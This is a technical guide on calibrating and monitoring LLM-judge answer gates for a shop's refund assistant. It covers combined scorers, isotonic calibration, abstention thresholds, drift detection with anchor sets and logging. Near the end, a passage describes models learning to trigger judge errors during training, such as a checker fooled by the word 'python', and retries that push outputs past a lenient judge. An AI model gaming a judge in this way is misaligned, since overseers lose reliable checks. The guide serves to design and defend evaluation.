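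*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler combinations, most of which fit one weight per judge or none. It used seven judges and four benchmarks, with 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The simpler combinations had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of these the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Many of the differences were small. With the most labels, the squared errors were 0.186 and 0.203 on LLMBar but 0.2324 and 0.2331 on chatbot preferences.

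Tables can perform better when the meaning of one verdict depends on the others. In artificial data built so that the right answer depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts, the table's error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 with enough labels to cover every combination. None of the real benchmarks showed much of this dependence.

Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a default, using a quarter of the labels to choose candidate judges, half for fitting and a quarter to pick the best combination. For the shop's 200 labels, that means 50, 100 and 50. The last 50 would contain about ten unacceptable outputs, too few to distinguish similar combinations, and a final test would need new labels. In such cases, they advise starting with one strong judge, a plain average and one or two simple weighted combinations, and adding complexity only when it improves results on labels not used for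 fitting. Tools such as *AutoMetrics* (2025), which generates judges and fits a regression over them and existing measures, make it easy to try many combinations, but they still need labels.

### Evidence on mixing all three kinds

Studies that mix code, embeddings and LLM judges are rare, and the code in them usually counts shared words instead of testing a fact.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had people rate how closely a model's next turn in a conversation matched the turn a professional writer had written. They fitted several combinations of 12 measures to these ratings, then applied the fitted combinations unchanged to two other datasets. The table shows correlations with the human ratings of content.

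| Scorer | Original data | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best word-overlap measure | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Best LLM judge | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Linear combination | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

A different kind of scorer was best on each dataset, and the linear combination matched the best one every time. This is a good reason to combine scorers when a team doesn't yet know which kind will work. The random forest, a more flexible model, did best on the data it was fitted to but worse than all three individual scorers on the other datasets. For style, the linear combination transferred less well, falling from 0.50 to 0.28 and 0.32.

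The setup favours embedding similarity because the raters were judging closeness to a reference. The paper describes its LLM judges as reference-free, which would put them at a disadvantage. The 0.58 for cosine similarity therefore doesn't apply to the shop.

In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) combined scorers by vote to decide which of two texts was closer in style to a reference text. BLEU alone was right 73.3% of the time, and a weighted vote of two word-overlap measures and two style encoders was right 78.0% of the time. GPT-4.1 alone reached 81.5%, and adding two word-overlap measures and an encoder raised this to 82.1%, a difference well within noise. The weights came from each scorer's accuracy on the same data, so even that small gain is probably overstated. A vote of GPT-4.1 and three other LLM judges was less accurate than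 GPT-4.1 alone, at 79.3%.

The scorers' errors differed more between kinds than within them. On the author-recognition task, a word-overlap measure and a style encoder disagreed on 35% of cases, while two word-overlap measures disagreed on 22% and two encoders on 28%. Together with the scorers' accuracies, these rates imply error correlations of about 0.20 between the kinds, compared with 0.48 for the two word-overlap measures and 0.37 for the two encoders. This supports adding a different kind of scorer before adding another of the same kind. But GPT-4.1's result shows that different errors don't help much when the added scorers are much weaker.

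Neither study tested a gate that uses code to check facts, a judge to apply a policy and embedding similarity for a third task. The case for such a design therefore rests on evidence about its parts.

### A job for each scorer

Code should handle every condition it can test reliably, and a failure should be final. For the shop, these conditions are the order number, the amount and the number of refunds. The shop should fix the discount error that causes the check's four false rejections before it makes failures final.

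Code can do some of the judge's work too. A short program could look for a phrase such as "within 14 working days" in the explanation and compare the number with the policy. If the numbers differ, the output fails. If the explanation gives no number, as in "by next Friday", the program should leave the question to the judge. This check would catch the kettle explanation every time without rejecting unusual wording.

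*MTVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, divides the work in a similar way. Code checks the agent's actions and, where it can, determines which criteria apply to a conversation. The judges handle only questions that require reading, such as whether the caller changed her mind. *MTVA-Bench* tested its scorers on pairs of conversations that differed in exactly one behaviour, and four pairs produced all 36 expected labels. This shows that the judges respond to planted differences, but no blinded human ratings have yet confirmed that their scores agree with people's on ordinary conversations.

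The judge then scores what code can't settle, such as whether the explanation is clear and whether it promises something the policy doesn't allow. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and telling it to answer "Unknown" when the information is missing. A person can then review those cases, which forced verdicts would hide. If the shop can afford a second judge, it should first measure how many of the first judge's false passes the second would reject.

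Embedding similarity should not be able to pass an output, either alone or as part of a weighted score. Its usefulness also varies too much between tasks. On 45 legal answers graded by people, *BenGER* (2026) reports that sentence embeddings had a correlation of only 0.32 with the grade, compared with about 0.70 for word overlap. In the conversation data, embeddings did better than word overlap. The legal graders worked from a reference solution, which helps to explain why word overlap did so well there.

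That leaves similarity the job of flagging off-topic explanations. The judge would probably reject these anyway, so the shop should test the similarity warning on its labelled outputs and drop it if it catches nothing the judge misses.

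## Setting the gate and keeping it valid

An answer gate has to choose between two possible mistakes. If p is the chance that an output is acceptable, then:

- expected cost of passing = (1 − p) × cost of a false pass
- expected cost of blocking = p × cost of a false rejection

Passing is cheaper when

p > cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false rejection)

If a wrong explanation costs the invented shop nine times as much as a needless block, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

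The refund judge returns only a pass or a rejection, so p has two values. In the calibration set, 92% of the outputs it passes are acceptable (152 / 166), as are 24% of those it rejects (8 / 34). The threshold lies between these values, so the shop should follow the judge. With each false pass counted as 9 false rejections, following the judge is equivalent to 14 × 9 + 8 = 134 false rejections, compared with 160 for blocking everything and 360 for passing everything. If a false pass were 20 times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold would be 0.95, which is above 92%, so the judge's passes would no longer be safe enough.

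Netflix runs a live answer gate on the short messages that tell members why it recommends a title. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) give specificity three times the weight of sensitivity when they tune the gate's judges. A bad message that passes reaches members, while a good one that fails is only rewritten or dropped. Specificity is a share of the bad messages and sensitivity a share of the good ones, so the relative weight of a single error also depends on how many messages are good. If 80% were acceptable, one false pass would count as much as 12 false rejections, not three.

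### Turning scores into probabilities

A graded score gives the shop more thresholds to choose from, but a score of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being acceptable. Human labels have to establish what each score means. In this invented example, the judge has scored the 200 labelled outputs from 1 to 5:

| Judge's score | Outputs | Acceptable | Share acceptable | After isotonic regression |
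|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 53% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 60 | 48 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 95 | 93 | 98% | 98% |

*Isotonic regression* finds the least-squares fit to the labels in which the probability never falls as the score rises. Scores 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so it pools them and gives both 16 / 30, or 53%. Pooling leaves the average unchanged, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes, so the mapped scores still average 80%.

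With a threshold of 0.9, only explanations with a score of 5 pass. This gives 2 false passes and 67 false rejections, at a cost of 85. Passing the 4s as well would give 14 false passes and 19 false rejections, at a cost of 145. The stricter gate makes more than twice as many mistakes but has a much lower total cost.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to correct three LLM judges that were stricter than doctors. The researchers fitted a separate map for each judge and each of four scores, using 300 expert-panel scores of LLM diagnoses and 30 of diagnoses made on the ward. The judges' average difference from the panel fell to zero, but isotonic regression guarantees this on the data used to fit it. The maps also narrowed the spread of scores, because they raised low scores while the maximum stayed at 5.

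Isotonic regression can fit chance patterns in the labels. If the highest score occurs only five times, always on acceptable outputs, the method gives it a probability of 100%, even though the true share could plausibly be as low as 55%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfitted when combined judge scores took only a few distinct values. It recommends beta calibration, which fits a smooth curve with a few parameters, plus a penalty that limits how closely the curve can fit the data. When labels are scarce, it recommends falling back on Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters.

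*Quantile matching* maps a judge's score to the human score with the same rank in its own distribution:

mapped score = the human score below or at which the same share of outputs falls

If a strict judge gives 30% of outputs a score of 2 or lower and people give 30% a score of 3 or lower, quantile matching changes the judge's 2 to a 3. Subasic and colleagues update these percentages after each new label, and their version ranked first among the 17 methods they compared. It reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Another method had a slightly lower error of 0.52, so their version ranked first mostly because it matched the spread of human scores, which quantile matching is designed to do.

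For a cost-based gate, isotonic regression is the better choice. Quantile matching matches the two score distributions but ignores which judge score belongs to which human score. If a judge scored at random, quantile matching would still give its scores the same distribution as the human ones, whereas isotonic regression would move them all towards the average human score. With pass-or-reject labels, quantile matching only brings the judge's pass rate close to the human one. People accept 80% of the shop's explanations, so roughly the 80% that the judge scores highest would pass, regardless of the cost of a false pass.

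A few hundred labels can be enough to fit a map. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, the error was typically 5–6% above its lowest value after 200 labels and about 9% above it after 100. None of the methods worked well on a benchmark with a different rubric for each item, so the shop should fit one map per criterion. It should also refit each map whenever the judge changes.

Neither method can reorder outputs by quality. *Causal Judge Evaluation* addresses this by combining the judge's score with the answer's length before applying isotonic regression. Two answers with the same judge score can then get different probabilities, which helps if the judge favours long answers.

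### When the release interval includes the requirement

Suppose the shop requires a pass rate of at least 0.80 to release a new version. The raw interval from the 1,000 new explanations, 0.83 to 0.87, is entirely above this threshold. The corrected interval runs from 0.76 to 0.91, so the true rate could be above or below 0.80. A sensible rule is to release if the whole interval is above 0.80, block if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise collect more evidence or ask a person to decide.

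The number of labels the shop needs depends mainly on how far the true rate is from 0.80. If the true rate is 0.90, about 85 randomly chosen human labels give the shop an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate exceeds 0.80. If it is 0.83, the shop needs about 1,050 labels for the same chance.

A judge can reduce that number if the labels come from the new version. With unlimited verdicts from the refund judge, the PPI++ method would cut the 1,050 labels to about 640. With a judge whose sensitivity is 0.98 and specificity is 0.95, it would cut them to about 175. Improving the judge would therefore save far more labels here than running the current one on more outputs.

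The other option is for staff to review the new version's explanations before customers receive them. Their verdicts on a random sample also serve as labels. The shop should decide in advance how many labels to collect. If it recalculates the interval after every batch and releases the first time the result is favourable, a bad version is more likely to pass by chance.

### Minimum evidence as a bound

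A judge that catches 9 of 10 unacceptable outputs has an estimated specificity of 0.90, but we can say with 95% confidence only that its true specificity is at least 0.61. A specificity requirement should therefore apply to the lower bound.

If the judge makes no mistakes, the bound is easy to calculate. A judge with a true specificity of 0.90 would catch 29 out of 29 unacceptable outputs with a probability of 0.90²⁹ = 0.047. This is below 5%, so a perfect result on 29 supports a specificity of at least 0.90 at 95% confidence. A perfect result on 28 narrowly fails to. Each miss raises the number required:

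| Specificity to be supported | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.80 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |

These numbers count only unacceptable outputs. To find 29 in a random sample, the shop would have to label about 145 outputs if 20% are unacceptable, or 580 if 5% are. It could plant errors instead, but it would learn little about how the judge handles other mistakes from 29 explanations with the same wrong payment time. The refund judge's result of 26 out of 40 is only enough to support a specificity just over 0.5.

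Many teams instead require a fixed minimum level of agreement, such as a kappa of 0.7. These minimums are conventions that don't account for how serious a mistake would be. Kappa also depends on the share of acceptable outputs. With the same error rates, the refund judge's kappa was 0.64 when 80% of outputs were acceptable and 0.18 when 99% were.

The minimum specificity a judge needs depends on the cost ratio and on the share of outputs that are acceptable. With a cost ratio of nine, at least 90% of the outputs the judge passes must be acceptable. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.95, this requires a specificity of 0.58 when 80% of all outputs are acceptable, and 0.89 when half are.

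Kong and colleagues have at least three people label each message in a weekly sample and use the majority verdict as the standard. On each measure, the judge must score no more than two standard deviations below the average rater. This floor avoids penalising the judge when a week's messages are difficult, but a standard deviation from three people is unreliable, and one careless rater can make the floor very low. If three raters had specificities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the floor would be 0.59, and the refund judge would pass. A fixed minimum based on costs would prevent this.

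### Letting the judge abstain

The gate can send uncertain explanations to staff instead of passing or blocking them. If a staff check is always right and costs half as much as a false rejection, the cheapest rule is to pass an explanation when p is above 0.944, block it when p is below 0.5 and send everything in between to staff.

That rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, instead use human labels to decide how confident a judge must be before anyone relies on it. Their judges choose the better of two answers, and the standard is the human majority. The method has four steps:

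1. Estimate the judge's confidence in each verdict. The researchers prompt the judge up to five times, each time with a few different examples of human preferences, and average the probabilities it gives each answer. The higher average is the confidence.
2. Choose the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people and the risk that the guarantee fails. The example below uses 10% for both.
3. Start with the strictest confidence threshold. Count how many labelled cases it accepts and how many of those verdicts disagree with people, then calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
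4. Lower the threshold one step at a time, and stop before the first one whose bound is above the limit.

Here is how steps 3 and 4 might go with 500 labelled cases:

| Minimum confidence | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 8 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| 0.80 | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 10.7% |

The method selects 0.90. The observed rate at 0.80 is also below 10%, but that could be due to chance. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the overall risk at 10% without a correction for testing several.

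Cases below the threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and cases that no judge accepts go to people. In a test on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the judges decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs, each on a random split of the data. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone met the target in only 47.5% of runs and covered 57.7% of cases, so the guarantee reduced coverage by only two percentage points.

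The method requires the labelled cases and the new ones to be random draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and evaluating answers from others, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. Both sets came from the same collection of chatbot conversations, so switching to a different kind of request could make the method miss its target more often.

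The guarantee also covers accepted verdicts on average, with passes and fails counted together, so a judge that confidently passes everything can satisfy it when unacceptable outputs are rare. To use the method in its answer gate, the shop should calibrate passes separately, so that the limit applies to the share of passed explanations that are unacceptable.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, offer a weaker guarantee that accepts more verdicts. Their judge also compares two answers, and they ask it in both orders and average the probabilities. If the order changes its choice, the average moves towards 0.5 and counts as uncertain. They then select the loosest threshold that satisfies

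errors among accepted verdicts ≤ target error rate × number accepted − 1

The "− 1" allows for the worst possible result on the next, unseen case. In the example above, a target of 10% permits 24 errors among 250 accepted verdicts. There are 20, so SCOPE's rule would select 0.80, where Jung and colleagues' rule selects 0.90. SCOPE controls the error rate on average over many possible calibration sets, while Jung and colleagues' rule limits the risk that a team's own set leads to a bad threshold. A team that calibrates only once has good reason to prefer the second guarantee, which is stricter.

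With a target error of 10%, SCOPE's average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% on three sets of human preferences. On MT-Bench, it accepted 24.6% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 54.3% of the largest judge's. With a target of 5%, those shares fell to 1.8% and 7.2%. SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simple threshold on the judge's probability. That gain must come from the two-order confidence measure, because subtracting 1 only makes the rule stricter.

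SCOPE needs the probability of each possible verdict from the judge, which some hosted models don't provide. Its confidence measure also relies on swapping the order of two answers, so the shop would need a different measure for single explanations. Badshah and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Low confidence is a good reason to have a person decide a case, but not always to buy more labels. In Jung and colleagues' data, people agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on cases the judges declined and 90.2% on cases they decided, so many declined cases were disputed among people too. Lail separates such disagreement from the judge's lack of information by treating the judge's prediction as a number of imaginary labels. Suppose the prediction for each of two explanations counts as five labels, split evenly between pass and reject. The first explanation has no human labels, and the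 second has ten, also split evenly. The total uncertainty is the same for both, but the shop would learn much more from a new label on the first.

In Lail's test, the judge's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every case, which explains why choosing the cases with the fewest labels worked about as well as this method. For the shop, the lesson is to give each uncertain explanation one decision and to use extra labels on kinds of explanation that few people have checked.

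### How a valid gate becomes invalid

A judge can change while its name stays the same, for example when its provider updates the model. If the pass rate then falls, the shop can't tell whether the assistant got worse or the judge got stricter. It's harder to notice that a judge has become more lenient, because the pass rate can hold steady while the assistant gets worse.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an *anchor set*, a fixed set of outputs with human labels that the current judge keeps rescoring. Changes in the assistant can't affect these outputs, so a new gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through a stream of 1,200 answers, which raised most average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five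 answers, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 runs.

Repeated checking can also cause false alarms. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, run after every new anchor score, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's monitor works like a series of bets that the judge has shifted. If the judge hasn't shifted, the winnings are unlikely ever to grow large, however often the team checks. The monitor raises an alarm when the bets have multiplied the starting stake a hundredfold, and it did so falsely in 2 of 60 runs.

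Li's monitor tracks the average gap, so it could miss a judge that becomes stricter on good outputs and more lenient on bad ones. A gate should also track sensitivity and specificity on the anchors. The shop doesn't need to wait for an alarm when it changes the judge itself. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning the labelled set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or decoding settings change, and pausing or reverting if reliability drops.

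Anchors can't show what happens when the assistant changes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without reference answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder questions don't explain the drop, because the comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. Weak models' solutions more often contained contradictions and other obvious errors, while a strong model could make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

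Some of the drop may have other causes. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 belong to the same family, and the answer checker may have marked some of the stronger model's right answers as wrong, although an LLM judge reviewed them to reduce this. But nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning, so neither cause is likely to explain most of the drop.

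The effect can cancel out an improvement in the assistant. Suppose the shop switches to a better model and the share of unacceptable explanations falls from 20% to 10%. If the judge's specificity also falls, from 0.65 to 0.17, unacceptable explanations that pass the judge and reach customers rise from 7.0% to 8.3% of all explanations.

New inputs can invalidate a gate even if the judge and the assistant stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and reports that repeatedly revising the judge's prompt can restore its performance, although the best time to revise depends on the judge and the cost. At Netflix, people label about 300 messages a week, with extra weight on new titles, and the team checks those titles separately. The judges stayed within the human range throughout a five-week experiment, so the team has never tested its response to an alarm in live use. The reviewers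 also found messages that met every criterion and were still confusing. This problem doesn't show up in agreement figures because the rubric doesn't cover it.

Optimising the assistant against the judge is the most dangerous change, because training reinforces outputs that the judge wrongly passes. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from errors that a model can learn to trigger. In one training experiment they cite, flipping the reward on 40% of questions lowered final accuracy only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A judge with a low false-pass rate before training can therefore still be unsafe to train against.

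Retries create a milder form of the same pressure. Netflix's system sends a rejected message back with the judge's reason and allows three more attempts. Suppose the refund assistant always writes "14 days" and the judge passes each draft independently with probability 0.35. At least one of four drafts would then pass 82% of the time (1 − 0.65⁴). Real verdicts on similar drafts are less independent, but the shop should still measure specificity on explanations that passed after a retry.

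### When to relabel and what to log

Each kind of change calls for a different check before the gate makes further decisions:

| What changed | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, provider, prompt or settings | Rescore all anchors, recalculate both error rates and refit any score map |
| The assistant's model or prompt | Label a random sample of the new version's outputs |
| Products, policies or kinds of request | Label outputs of the new kind and report them separately |
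| The rubric | Relabel the calibration set and the anchors |
| The assistant, after tuning against the judge | Label new outputs, and test the judge on empty and formulaic answers |
| Nothing that anyone knows of | Label a small random sample at regular intervals |

The regular sample must include explanations that the judge passed. If staff see only rejected and uncertain cases, they will find false rejections but never confident false passes. When a check fails, the shop can return to the previous judge if that version is still available, or send explanations to staff until it has new labels. Kong and colleagues keep the previous rubric so that they can return to it, and they require a person to approve each new one.

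For every verdict, the shop should log the output, the judge's raw score and reason, the gate's decision and any later human decision. It should also record the exact versions of the assistant, judge, prompt, rubric and code, along with the threshold and score map in use. It should separately count calls that fail or return no usable verdict.

The record for each calibration set should include when and how the shop chose the outputs, who labelled them, how many were unacceptable, and both error rates with their intervals. For a judge used in training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring its error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end. The shop can do the same before and after tuning the assistant's prompt.
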